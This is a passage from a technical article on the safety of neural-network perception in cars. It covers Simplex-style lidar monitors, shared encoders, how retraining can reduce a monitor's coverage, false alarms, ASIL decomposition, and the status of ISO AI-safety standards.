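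Testing in hard situations makes the task manageable. In the Eckhardt-Lee example, two networks both fail in one situation out of 10,000 overall, but in one out of 100 when the sun is low. A few hundred staged encounters in low sun would probably reveal the dependence, but the same number of ordinary encounters almost certainly wouldn't. The engineers should run both channels on the same encounters and count the joint misses, because separate failure rates don't show how often the channels fail together. They also need to know how common low sun is to convert the result into a rate for normal driving. The test covers only the hard situations that somebody thought to stage. Recordings from customers' cars can add others, as long as the search doesn't rely on one of the channels to detect the failure.

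## Monitors and fallback functions outside the network

A second channel that can drive the car has to do almost everything the first one does, so it is about as hard to verify. A monitor can be much simpler. To back up pedestrian detection, for example, it only has to detect that something solid is in the way and apply the brakes, and engineers may be able to analyse such a simple function completely. A monitor makes the car's safety depend less on whether the functions inside a shared network are separate, although it doesn't separate them.

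### The Simplex pattern

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed this idea for control systems under the name Simplex. The pattern has four parts:

1. A capable but unproven function does the normal work.
2. A simpler function, which engineers can verify, watches for danger.
3. A decision rule determines when the first function may no longer be in charge.
4. A fallback action then keeps the system safe.

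Perception Simplex, by Bansal and colleagues, applies the pattern to obstacle detection. The unproven function is the car's ordinary driving software, including its neural networks, and the simpler function is a lidar detector without learned parts. If the detector finds an obstacle the car could hit that is missing from the networks' output, the car brakes to a stop.

The monitor must trigger the fallback early enough for it to work. At 50 km/h, with braking at 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car needs about 15 metres to stop. A monitor that intervenes 10 metres before the obstacle is too late, however reliable it is. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states this requirement formally. The car must start within a set of states, and in every state in that set it must have a safe action that keeps it in the set.

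If all four parts work, the argument for collision avoidance does not depend on any claim about the network's weights, training data or internal structure. This makes the pattern attractive for a network whose functions share an encoder.

### What the monitor must not share with the network

A monitor that relies on the network's perception of the road repeats the network's mistakes. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) criticize several proposed safety functions for this, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances. These functions check the car's planned movements against the same list of objects that the planner uses. If the network leaves a pedestrian off the list, the rules permit the car to drive through the pedestrian's position. The monitor therefore needs to process sensor data independently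 of the network, preferably from a different kind of sensor.

The monitor also needs its own code and partition, because a fault in the network's program could otherwise overwrite the monitor or keep it from running. Even a separate partition may not be enough on a shared processor. In *SafeDSE*, Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026) distinguish two kinds of fault in a doer/checker pair. A checker on the doer's core covers only systematic faults, such as design errors. To cover random hardware faults in that core, it must run on another one. They also treat all the cores on one card as a single fault-containment region, since these share a power supply and a clock.

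Some networks have an extra head that estimates how uncertain the other outputs are. Using this head as a monitor adds almost no computation, but its usefulness is limited because it takes h as input, like every other head, and so gives the same uncertainty for any two images with the same h.

Suppose that in the two-number example an empty road gives h = (0.1, 0.1), and that glare reduces an image of a child to the same values. The pedestrian score is 0.3 in both cases, below the threshold of 0.6. The uncertainty head has learned to output low uncertainty for empty roads, so it also outputs low uncertainty for the child. Training the head further can't fix this, because h is the same for both images.

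Such a head can still be useful when an error makes h unlike anything in the training data. Developers can use it to slow the car down early, but they can't count it as the independent check.

### A lidar detector with provable limits

The detector in Perception Simplex uses Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that needs no training. Bansal and colleagues analysed the part of it that separates the road from everything standing on it. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, 64 in their example, and measures one column of points at a time. The algorithm processes each column from the bottom up:

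1. It assumes that the lowest point lies on the road.
2. It calculates the slope of the line between each point and the one below it.
3. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, here 10 degrees, it marks the upper point as part of an obstacle.
4. It marks all higher points in that column as obstacle points too.

```
slope between neighbouring points:   α = atan2(Δz, Δx)
obstacle if                          |α_r − α_(r−1)| > 10°
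```

Suppose one beam hits the road 20 metres ahead, and the next hits a box at 20.4 metres, 6 centimetres above the ground. The line between the two points rises at about 8.5 degrees, so the algorithm classifies the second point as road. If a third beam hits the box 18 centimetres above the ground, the line from the second point to the third is vertical, and the algorithm detects the box.

The main theorem generalises this example. On a flat road, with an exact sensor and a vertical obstacle, the algorithm detects the obstacle if and only if either at least two beams in a column hit it, or one beam hits it and the slope exceeds the threshold. Further results cover sloping surfaces, sloping roads, measurement noise, and obstacles that begin above the ground, such as the body of a car with 27 centimetres of clearance.

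For a lidar mounted 2.18 metres above the road, as on the cars that recorded the Waymo Open Dataset, the minimum height for certain detection stayed below 0.5 metres at every distance up to 75 metres in all three cases the researchers plotted. A standing child is well above that minimum, but a person lying on the road may not be.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

| Condition | When it fails |
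|---|---|
| Every beam that hits something solid returns a measurable echo | Rain, fog, smoke, dust, or extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces |
| The obstacle is wide enough for a column of beams to hit it | Objects narrower than about 18 cm at 75 m, or 5 cm at 20 m |
| At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle | Obstacles closer than 6.7 m, unless lower sensors cover that area |
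| The obstacle's surface is steeper than the threshold | Flat or gently sloping objects |

The table states these conditions in terms of metres, degrees and weather, so an engineer can decide whether a road, a sensor and a type of obstacle meet them. This is an advantage over the proofs for neural networks described earlier, which hold for sets of pixel values that nobody can translate into traffic situations.

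The researchers also tested the detector on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from the Waymo dataset. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles. Of these, 93,030 were far enough away, and only 7,565 of those posed a risk of collision. A detection counted if it covered at least 75% of the obstacle's width as seen from the car and overestimated the distance by no more than 10 centimetres plus 5%.

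By these criteria the detector found 7,402 of the obstacles and apparently missed 163. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand, and no misses remained. In 153 cases they judged that the label was larger than the real obstacle or out of place, and in the other ten the algorithm had split a single vehicle into two objects.

The test is weaker evidence than it appears. Many of the obstacles are the same objects in consecutive frames, so there are far fewer than 7,565 independent cases, and the researchers themselves decided which apparent misses to excuse. The test is a useful check that the geometry describes a real sensor, but most of the confidence has to come from the proof. The proof covers only the separation of road and obstacle points, not the later steps that improve precision.

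Engineers can calculate a speed limit from the detection limits. Suppose detection of the lowest obstacle they care about is guaranteed only within 40 metres. With the same braking and a total delay of half a second, the car can stop in that distance from about 78 km/h. A range of 75 metres would allow about 111 km/h. In practice, both speeds should be somewhat lower to allow for the largest permitted error in distance.

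The most serious restriction for the camera example is that the collision guarantee assumes stationary obstacles. The lidar can detect a walking pedestrian in any single frame, but the proof doesn't show that the car will stop in time if she steps into its path. The 2026 paper notes that the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, and concludes that it applies directly to highways with separated carriageways. Even there, a vehicle that cuts in at close range is a problem. The paper describes crossing traffic as an open problem, and crossing pedestrians are the main reason the example includes the brake.

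### Borrowing lane detection from the network

Perception Simplex brakes more often than necessary because its lidar detector doesn't detect lanes, so a car parked beside the lane can register as an obstacle in it. Synergistic Simplex therefore lets the safety layer use lane boundaries from the learned layer. The self-driving car brakes for an obstacle the learned layer missed in its own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest.

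Designers normally forbid such a link because it lets errors from an unverified network reach the monitor. Bansal and colleagues argue that the link is acceptable under certain conditions. They represent the software as a graph. Each node is a function, and each arrow is a dependence along which a fault can spread with some probability. In the table below, f1 is the probability that a lane fault leads to an unsafe driving decision, f2 is the same probability for an obstacle fault, and f3 is the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. The numbers in brackets are for f1 = 0.5, f2 = 0.8 and f3 = 0.5.

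| What the network gets wrong | No monitor | Monitor without lanes | Monitor with lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | f2 (0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| Lanes only | f1 (0.5) | f1 (0.5) | f1 (0.5) |
| Both | f1 + f2 − f1f2 (0.9) | f1 (0.5) | f1 + f2f3 − f1f2f3 (0.7) |

The guarantee in the first row still holds, because when only obstacle detection fails, the borrowed lanes are correct and the monitor still prevents the collision. When both functions fail, the borrowed lanes make the monitor less effective. The researchers accept this because borrowing the lanes reduces unnecessary braking.

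They allow the monitor to use only functions that are independent of obstacle detection, and they prove that it must not use anything upstream, meaning anything that obstacle detection itself depends on. The weak point is their definition of "independent", which requires only that no chain of arrows leads from one function to the other. Two heads on one encoder satisfy it, because neither reads the other's output:

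```
             +--> lanes -------> monitor --> brake
image --> F -|
             +--> obstacles ---> driving decision
```

The learned layer in the paper's main experiment is TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving network that computes lanes and objects from shared features. The encoder F is upstream of obstacle detection, so the paper's theorem forbids a direct link from F to the monitor. But the definition still permits an error in F to reach the monitor through the lane output.

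For example, an encoder error could make the network miss a stopped car and also shift the lane boundary by a metre. The lidar detects the car, but the shifted boundary places it in the next lane, so the monitor releases the throttle instead of braking. The monitor would have braked if it had not used the network's lane boundary.

The researchers anticipate this objection, arguing that a car with wrong lane boundaries is unsafe anyway and that neither version of the monitor comes with any guarantee in that case. This is formally correct, but they also write that faulty lane detection introduces no new failure modes compared with Perception Simplex, and the last row of their calculation contradicts this.

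How much the link matters depends on how often both outputs fail together. Suppose each is wrong in one encounter in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would be wrong in one encounter in a million, and with the numbers in the table the link would add 2 × 10⁻⁷ unsafe decisions per encounter. If half of each output's failures came from the shared encoder, the link would add about 10⁻⁴, roughly 500 times as much. In Munir's experiments on YOLOP, faults in the shared backbone damaged lane lines and object detection together, so the second case can't be dismissed.

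The paper's experiments don't measure this. In a driving simulator, the researchers replayed actions that the network had chosen on an empty road, which simulates a missed obstacle but leaves lane detection intact. They ran each setup ten times, in daylight and without traffic:

| Setup | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in a nearby lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Collision in every run | Completed all runs |
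| Monitor without lanes | No collisions | Completed 10% of runs |
| Monitor with lanes | No collisions | Completed 70% of runs |

Correct lane information therefore makes the monitor much less obstructive. A separate source of this information would keep most of the benefit without the shared encoder. It could be a small network or a conventional algorithm, although Bloomfield and Rushby warn that conventional algorithms may also be hard to verify.

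Sending information from the monitor to the planner raises fewer concerns. Before braking, the monitor can send the planner data on the missed obstacle and request a new plan. It then checks the new plan by its own rules and brakes if the plan fails, so this requires no trust in the planner. In a separate simulation with this link, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs, because it sometimes changed lanes early enough that it didn't need to brake.

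### How further training can make a monitor less effective

Engineers describe the benefit of a monitor by its coverage, which is the probability that it prevents an accident when the monitored function creates a dangerous situation. The accident rate is then:

```
accident rate = failure rate × (1 − coverage)

before retraining:   10⁻³ × (1 − 0.99) = 1 × 10⁻⁵
after retraining:    10⁻⁴ × (1 − 0.80) = 2 × 10⁻⁵
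```

In this illustration, the network becomes ten times more reliable and the car has twice as many accidents, although nobody has touched the monitor. The reason is that coverage depends on which failures the network produces. The following table counts them per million encounters and assumes that the monitor handles every easy failure and no hard one:

| Network | Easy failures | Hard failures | Coverage | Accidents |
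|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 990 | 10 | 99% | 10 |
| Retraining removes easy failures | 90 | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| Retraining also adds hard failures | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20 |

Coverage can fall without making the car less safe. In the second row, the car is exactly as safe as before because retraining removed only failures that the monitor would have caught. The car becomes less safe only if retraining adds failures that the monitor can't handle.

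Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed in simulation that this can happen. They trained one end-to-end driving network and saved it at five stages. The monitor used lidar, had no learned parts and stayed the same throughout. Each saved version drove each of 2,400 test scenarios, which covered four levels of traffic, until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed each trip with the monitor and let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so it could prevent crashes but not cause any.

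| Traffic | Network version | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Default | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In heavier traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. The difference in default traffic is too small to mean much. Averaged over all four traffic levels, combining the fifth version's crash rate with the coverage measured on the second gives a prediction of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the measured rate was 0.174.

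This is evidence that the effect exists, but not that it is common. The simulated car was far too unsafe for any road, and the results come from a single course of training. Terrosi and colleagues make the same point, and conclude that a safety argument cannot assume that the effect is absent. They recommend testing the network and the monitor together after every change to the network.

With a shared encoder, "every change" includes retraining F for sign reading. Measuring coverage again is laborious because only the network's failures count as test cases. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99%, engineers need about 300 independent failures, and the monitor must handle all of them. If the network fails once in 10,000 encounters, collecting that many failures takes about three million encounters, so most of the encounters would have to be simulated or staged.

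The lidar detector is geometrically guaranteed to find every sufficiently large obstacle under certain conditions, regardless of which ones the network misses. Retraining the network therefore can't reduce the detector's coverage under those conditions, but it can change how many of the network's misses fall outside them. For example, the remaining misses might occur mostly in heavy rain, where the guarantee doesn't hold.

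### The case for minimising trust in learned parts

Bloomfield and Rushby generalise the argument for monitors into what they call the dependability perspective, in which designers rely on simpler components around the learned one. They give little or no credit to careful training, testing and built-in restrictions, which designers who take the opposing "trustworthiness perspective" use to try to make the learned component itself reliable enough.

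They start from the limits of testing. If a system runs for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another n hours without failure is only about even. Showing the failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour that aircraft need would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Aviation can rely on shorter tests because an understanding of the design justifies strong confidence that it contains no serious faults. With 95% confidence of this kind, they write, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more.

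They consider this understanding infeasible for neural networks at present, because training produces the behaviour by experiment rather than from a design that someone can examine. The remaining option is to tolerate the network's faults by using a guard that engineers do understand.

The guard on a self-driving car also has to perceive the road. In a city, it may need learned perception to find other road users, and then it has the same weakness as the system it guards. An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed region of airspace can have a fully assured guard, because conventional navigation can determine its position. Designers can sometimes avoid the perception problem by changing the task, for instance by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track.

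Bloomfield and Rushby write that, on ordinary roads, the guards engineers can assure intervene crudely, while nobody can assure the guards that intervene sensibly. They propose using both in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A station has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that corrects deviations, and a shutdown system that provides the safety guarantee. In a car, these would be the main driving network, a second learned system concerned only with safety, and a conventional emergency brake.

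In their example, a cardboard box lies on the road. The main system recognises it and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an unknown obstacle and stop hard. The middle layer also treats the box as an unknown obstacle, but early enough to change lanes. Only the emergency brake counts towards the safety claim, and the middle layer makes emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable.

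The coverage results complicate this design. The middle layer probably removes the easy cases first, so the emergency brake gets a harder mix of cases than it would behind the main network alone. Engineers would have to measure the brake's coverage on the situations that get past both learned layers, or use a guarantee that doesn't depend on which situations reach the brake.

The proposal is an argument about architecture, without experiments, and its safety claim is no stronger than the last layer. For a car in mixed traffic, Bloomfield and Rushby don't identify a conventional guard that covers every hazard. They suggest several guards, each specialised for a narrow situation such as dense traffic or highway driving, and an assured detector that selects among them. They think this detector could conceivably work without machine learning, but nobody has shown this for city streets.

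### False alarms

A monitor that brakes for everything has perfect coverage but is useless. False alarms are hard to avoid because real emergencies are rare. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in a dangerous situation once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor checks the road ten times a second with one false alarm per million checks. The monitor brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours, or roughly 360 times for each pedestrian it saves.

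In the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, between 0.4% and 1% of the monitor's checks in safe conditions were false alarms. At ten checks a second, that averages one false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds, although they may have come in clusters. The Waymo test of the lidar detector measured only missed obstacles, not false alarms.

Unnecessary braking is a safety problem because the car behind may not stop in time. Terrosi and colleagues report that this happens often in road tests of some autonomous vehicles, but their simulation leaves it out. A complete calculation of the monitor's safety benefit has to subtract the accidents it causes from those it prevents.

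Engineers can require several detections in a row before the monitor brakes. At ten checks a second, waiting for a third detection adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres. They can also choose a milder first response, such as releasing the throttle. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the main driving software also has to account for the monitor, and may need to avoid a safe manoeuvre that would trigger the brake. Engineers then have to design the two systems together, even though the safety argument depends on keeping them separate.

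### Functions without a safe fallback

Simplex needs a fallback that is safe whenever the monitor might trigger it. Braking is often safe when the danger is an obstacle ahead. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite an analysis that sorts 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories, and braking does not help in some of these. A stationary car can also be a hazard. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services.

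The right fallback depends on how the output is used. If the sign reader only informs the driver, a blank display is safe. If the car set its own speed from the signs, no default speed would be safe, since 30 km/h is dangerous on a motorway and 120 km/h is dangerous near a school. Checking the reading against a map might reveal the error, but the car would still need a way to determine which of the two is right. Handing control to the driver works only if an attentive driver is present.

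An aircraft in flight can't stop, so the fallback when it leaves its permitted airspace is a conventional guidance system that keeps flying it and is good enough to bring it back. The more a fallback has to do, the closer it comes to a second full channel, with the cost and common weaknesses that involves.

When a foundation model serves many functions, each safety-related function needs a check that doesn't use the model and a fallback that is safe for that function. A lidar monitor with an emergency brake protects against missed obstacles, whichever part of the model caused the miss, but it doesn't protect against errors in steering, speed choice or the advice the model gives the driver. Where engineers can't provide both a check and a fallback, the safety argument still depends on the model itself.

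## Assigning integrity levels and writing the safety argument

The camera's developers have to decide which parts must meet ASIL B, then convince an assessor that those parts do and that the rest can't interfere with them. They can rely on the network itself, a partition between two networks, a monitor or redundant channels, and the choice determines what they have to prove.

### The structure of a safety argument

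A safety argument, also called a safety case or assurance argument, connects a claim to evidence through reasoning that someone else can check. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires this for every safety claim. The argument should also state its assumptions. For the camera, the top level could look like this:

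```
Claim: missed pedestrians do not create an unreasonable risk
  |-- the requirement is right           <- hazard analysis
  |-- the detector finds pedestrians     <- tests under defined conditions
  |-- hardware faults are rare or caught <- failure rates, fault injection
  |-- other software cannot disturb it   <- partition tests
  |-- updates do not invalidate this     <- change analysis, regression tests
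```

The main guidance on such arguments for AI in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO says the applications are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product, so the document concentrates on principles for building an argument for each project. An assessor of the camera therefore has no complete checklist.

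*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example in which an autonomous vehicle has to recognise stop signs. The analysis starts from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then accounts for how many signs the car passes, how many camera frames show each one, and the car's stopping distance. The detector must therefore find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and, in more than 99% of frames, avoid reporting a sign that does not exist.

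Percentages of frames can be misleading. A detector that misses each sign in 5% of its frames meets the first requirement, and the car would still stop every time. But a detector that detects nineteen out of twenty signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth also scores 95%. At 30 frames per second, one false detection per 100 frames is about one every three seconds, so the software that combines the frames has to filter out nearly all of these detections. A safety argument for pedestrian detection would need a limit on missed pedestrians as well as a limit on missed frames.

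Hawkins covers only errors caused by weaknesses in the trained network, and assumes that developers deal with hardware failures and computing platform faults elsewhere. The camera's safety argument also has to cover these failures and faults.

### Four designs for the camera

The costs in milliseconds and megabytes come from the running example.

| Design | Claim | Main evidence | Assumption most likely to fail | Main cost |
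|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network at ASIL B | The encoder and both heads are good enough for emergency braking | Records of all training data, pedestrian tests, fault injection | The test images represent what the car will encounter | ASIL B work on signs; pedestrian tests repeated whenever F changes |
| Separate network for signs | The sign reader can't disturb pedestrian detection, and the pedestrian network is good enough | Partition tests, plus the same evidence for the pedestrian network | The same | 44 ms per image instead of 24, and 76 MB instead of 40 |
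| ASIL B monitor, no credit for the network | The monitor brakes in time, whatever the network does | Analysis and tests of the monitor, partition tests | The monitor's guarantee covers the pedestrians who matter, including those who step into the road | A second sensor, unnecessary braking |
| Braking requirement split over two channels | Each channel can trigger the brake in time, and they rarely fail together | Evidence for each channel, plus tests for joint failures | The channels are independent enough | A second complete channel, very large joint tests |

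### Why ASIL B is hard for a whole network

An ASIL determines which development methods ISO 26262 recommends, and most of the software methods are designed for code that programmers write to meet a specification. For ASIL B, for example, the standard highly recommends tests that exercise every branch in the code. The program that runs a neural network does much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a few images may be enough to reach every branch. Full coverage therefore doesn't show that the weights can recognise a child at dusk. Reviewers can also trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it implements, but nobody can say which of the 10 million weights implement "detect pedestrians".

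*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) acknowledges the mismatch between learned functions, whose development is driven less by a specification and more by data, and the software part of IEC 61508, which was written for conventional software life cycles. The report adds that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

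The National Academies describe the data as the real specification of a learned component. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible image. Safety therefore depends on the network responding sensibly to inputs between its training examples. Since formal methods do not scale to large networks, verification must rely on testing.

Developers can still write a safety argument for ASIL B. They can apply ISO 26262 to the hardware and the program that executes the network, and ISO/PAS 8800 to the data and the learned behaviour. But the argument about the data and learned behaviour depends mainly on tests, and careful documentation can't compensate for test images that don't represent real driving conditions.

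Including the sign reader makes this harder. The developers also have to justify the sign labels and sign training at ASIL B. If they update the sign reader six times a year, each update changes F, and each regression test uses 30,000 new pedestrians, as in the earlier example, they need 180,000 new pedestrians a year to test pedestrian detection, which the updates weren't intended to change.

Freezing the encoder avoids these repeated tests and lets the sign head stay at QM in its own partition.

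### What a separate sign network changes

Giving pedestrian detection a separate network solves the interference problem. The ASIL B argument no longer has to cover sign data or sign updates, and assessors already know how to judge the evidence for a partition. Developers still have to show that the learned pedestrian detector meets ASIL B, and separating the networks does not make that easier.

### Giving the network no credit

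In the monitor design, which follows the approach Bloomfield and Rushby favour, the monitor alone carries the ASIL B braking requirement. The only thing developers have to show about the network is that it can't interfere with the monitor.

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, argue against treating it as a general solution. Their report comes from a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software with neural networks. They make several objections:

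- A safe fallback may be the hardest part of the whole design.
- Recognising danger may take a system as complex as the one it monitors, in which case it is probably better to put the effort into the monitored system.
- Switching between the two systems adds interactions that are hard to analyse.
- Even a perfect monitor only detects the network's failures. It doesn't show that the network does its job.

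They conclude that the network, together with its tracking software and its check for unfamiliar inputs, needs a high assurance level, and that an external monitor can't lower it. They leave open whether future work could justify some credit for the monitor.

Daedalean has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the objections are reasonable, though some matter more for the camera than others. Cima and colleagues accept that a relatively simple system can brake a car to a standstill, although they warn that standing still may be dangerous on a highway. The fallback is therefore a smaller problem for the camera than for an aircraft in flight. Recognising the danger is a bigger problem than the fallback, because the lidar guarantee described earlier doesn't cover crossing pedestrians. The developers would have to add evidence for them or restrict the claim to what the monitor covers.

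### ASIL decomposition

The two-channel design uses ASIL decomposition. As Sari and Reuss (2019) explain in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, engineers split a safety requirement into redundant ones, each of which achieves the safety goal by itself. They may then give the new requirements lower levels. For ASIL B, Part 9 of ISO 26262 permits two splits:

```
ASIL B  -->  ASIL A(B) + ASIL A(B)
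ASIL B  -->  ASIL B(B) + QM(B)
```

The letter in brackets records the original level. The engineers still have to integrate the two elements and show their independence at that level, ASIL B, and the target for random hardware failures stays the same. Sari and Reuss write that if the elements aren't sufficiently independent, each redundant requirement keeps the original level. The engineers then have two ASIL B requirements instead of one.

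An ASIL B requirement can't be split between two heads that share an encoder, because the heads don't fail independently. Suppose the developers add a head that marks the free road surface, and assign ASIL A(B) to it and to the pedestrian head. If each head misses one obstacle in 1,000, and half of these misses come from errors in F that affect both heads, then both miss about one obstacle in 2,000. If the failures were independent, both would miss one in a million. Splitting the requirement into ASIL B and QM has the same flaw, because F would belong to both halves.

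The developers could perhaps leave F at ASIL B and decompose only the requirements on the heads. That would save little effort, since F contains 90% of the weights and performs most of the computation that is hard to justify.

Two channels with their own sensors and networks are better candidates, although hard situations can make both fail together. An ordinary dependent failure analysis may overlook this because it covers faults, not conditions such as low sun. Sari and Reuss propose extending the analysis to the technological shortcomings addressed by ISO 21448.

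Decomposition also helps neural networks less than ordinary software. Decomposing to ASIL A changes branch coverage from highly recommended to recommended, but the main difficulty with a learned pedestrian detector is that it lacks a complete specification, and it still lacks one at the lower level.

The split into B(B) and QM(B) can be more useful if the ASIL B half is a conventional channel and the QM half is the network. This is close to the monitor design, but the network must also be able to meet the braking requirement alone and be independent of the other channel. Engineers who already have a sufficient ASIL B monitor therefore gain no formal benefit from claiming the network as the second half.

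A second requirement complicates the split, because the car must also not brake without reason. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) list some kinds of unintended braking as ASIL C, a higher level than the camera's own requirement. The voting rule determines which of the two requirements the engineers can split:

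| The car brakes if | "Brake for pedestrians" | "Do not brake without reason" |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel demands it | Can be split, since one channel covers for the other | Each channel carries the full level |
| Both channels demand it | Each channel carries the full level | Can be split |
| Two of three channels demand it | Redundant | Redundant, but the voter carries the full level of both |

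The "either" rule suits the camera's braking requirement, but it lets one false alarm stop the car. Engineers would have to develop each channel to the integrity level set for unintended braking, or add a simple limiter, developed to that level, that caps how hard and how long the car may brake.

### QM-rated components and the sign reader

Three of the four designs let the sign reader stay at QM. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that developers often misread this label as permission to skip safety analysis. A component can be QM under ISO 26262 and still cause a hazard that ISO 21448 requires developers to examine.

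ISO 26262 combines severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3), where higher numbers are worse, but the first assessment under ISO 21448 leaves out exposure. If severity and controllability are both above zero in that assessment, developers have to assess the residual risk.

The paper's example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car's perception software wrongly places it on a motorway when it is on a similar road alongside. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The paper rates this hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which gives QM. If exposure were E3, it would be ASIL A. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability require an assessment of the residual risk.

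This shows that the two standards can give different answers about one component, but not that the component is too dangerous, because the researchers only assume, for the sake of discussion, that the risk exceeds the acceptable limit. Their illustrative measurable requirements are inconsistent. The software has to be right at least 99% of the time and make at most one error in ten hours. At five classifications a second, it makes 180,000 in ten hours, so the first requirement allows 1,800 errors and the second allows one.

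The argument still matters for the sign reader. Suppose it shows 80 instead of 30. The classification then depends heavily on what drivers do with the wrong number:

| Rating of the misread speed limit | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| C0: drivers can generally be relied on to notice | No ASIL | No further assessment |
| S1, C1: minor injuries, simple to control | QM at any exposure | Assess the residual risk |
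| S3, E2, C1: possibly fatal, but rare | QM | Assess the residual risk |
| S3, E4, C1: possibly fatal and common | ASIL B | Assess the residual risk |

The QM label therefore depends partly on how drivers behave. If tests showed that many drivers trust the display more than what they see on the road, the developers would at least have to assess the residual risk, and they might have to raise the level. If the car set its own speed from the signs, there would be even less reason to assume that a driver would correct the error. Hawkins treats sign recognition as safety-related because the vehicle in that example acts on stop signs and speed limits itself.

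Abbaspour and colleagues go too far in demanding a full ISO 21448 analysis of every QM-rated AI perception component. For a sign display, a short assessment may be enough to show that the risk is acceptable.

The QM label also can't cover a shared encoder. The paper's example of a QM component is low-level perception, which finds edges and simple shapes for several functions, including emergency braking. Software that an ASIL B emergency brake depends on inherits ASIL B, so the only camera software that can be QM is the part used solely by the sign reader.

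### The AI-specific standards and their status

| Document | Status | Architecture, redundancy and supervision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024; technical report with information, not requirements | Clauses on switching to another system, supervision within safe limits, and redundancy and diversity |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024; due for revision | Adapts the redundancy patterns of TR 5469 to road vehicles; annex on architectural measures |
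| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Parts 1 to 3 | In draft; Part 3 a committee draft in April 2026 | Part 1 is to contain requirements on architectures |
| CoDANN II | Project 2020–2021; this version January 2024; not binding | Keep learned components small; a monitor doesn't lower the network's level |

TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by their influence on safety. In the whole-network design, the camera network is at Usage Level A1 because it makes decisions within a safety function. In the monitor design, the driving network fits Level C, which covers AI that is outside the safety function but can still affect it, for instance by changing how often a safety system has to act. A separate sign network could qualify for Level D, which requires "sufficient segregation" so that the AI has no effect on the safety function. TR 5469 gives a sandbox and a hypervisor as examples. Developers can put a sign head in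 a sandbox, but not the part of the encoder that the sign reader uses.

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define architectural or development measures and to provide an argument that these measures are effective. Developers must also analyse the AI system's outputs and, "where reasonably practicable", its architectural elements.

ISO lists the document for revision, and the form of its successor was still changing in early 2026. In February, ISO (2026) listed proposals for a first part on definitions and a second on general requirements. Both were proposed as publicly available specifications, which rank below full International Standards. In March, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* appeared as a preliminary proposal for a full standard. By 16 March, ISO had marked the competing specification, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*,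 as an abandoned proposal.

The TS 22440 series covers mostly the same subjects as TR 5469. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards, according to the project entry from DIN, the German standards body. ISO/IEC proposed Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects, including conventional safety functions that keep an AI-based system safe. The comment period for the examples in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026.

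None of the published scopes and contents lists mentions parameters that several functions share. The closest entries are an annex in ISO/PAS 8800 on identifying software units within systems based on neural networks, and a clause in TR 5469, under the problems of verification, titled "Non-separability of particular system behaviour". Cima and colleagues assign one assurance level to the network as a whole, but their advice to confine learning to the smallest possible block suggests avoiding foundation models. They limit their own networks to single images and leave tracking over time to conventional software.

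Developers of a shared network therefore have to work out this part of the argument themselves. They can do so in the required analysis of architectural elements, provided that they list F as an element and assign it the requirements of both functions.
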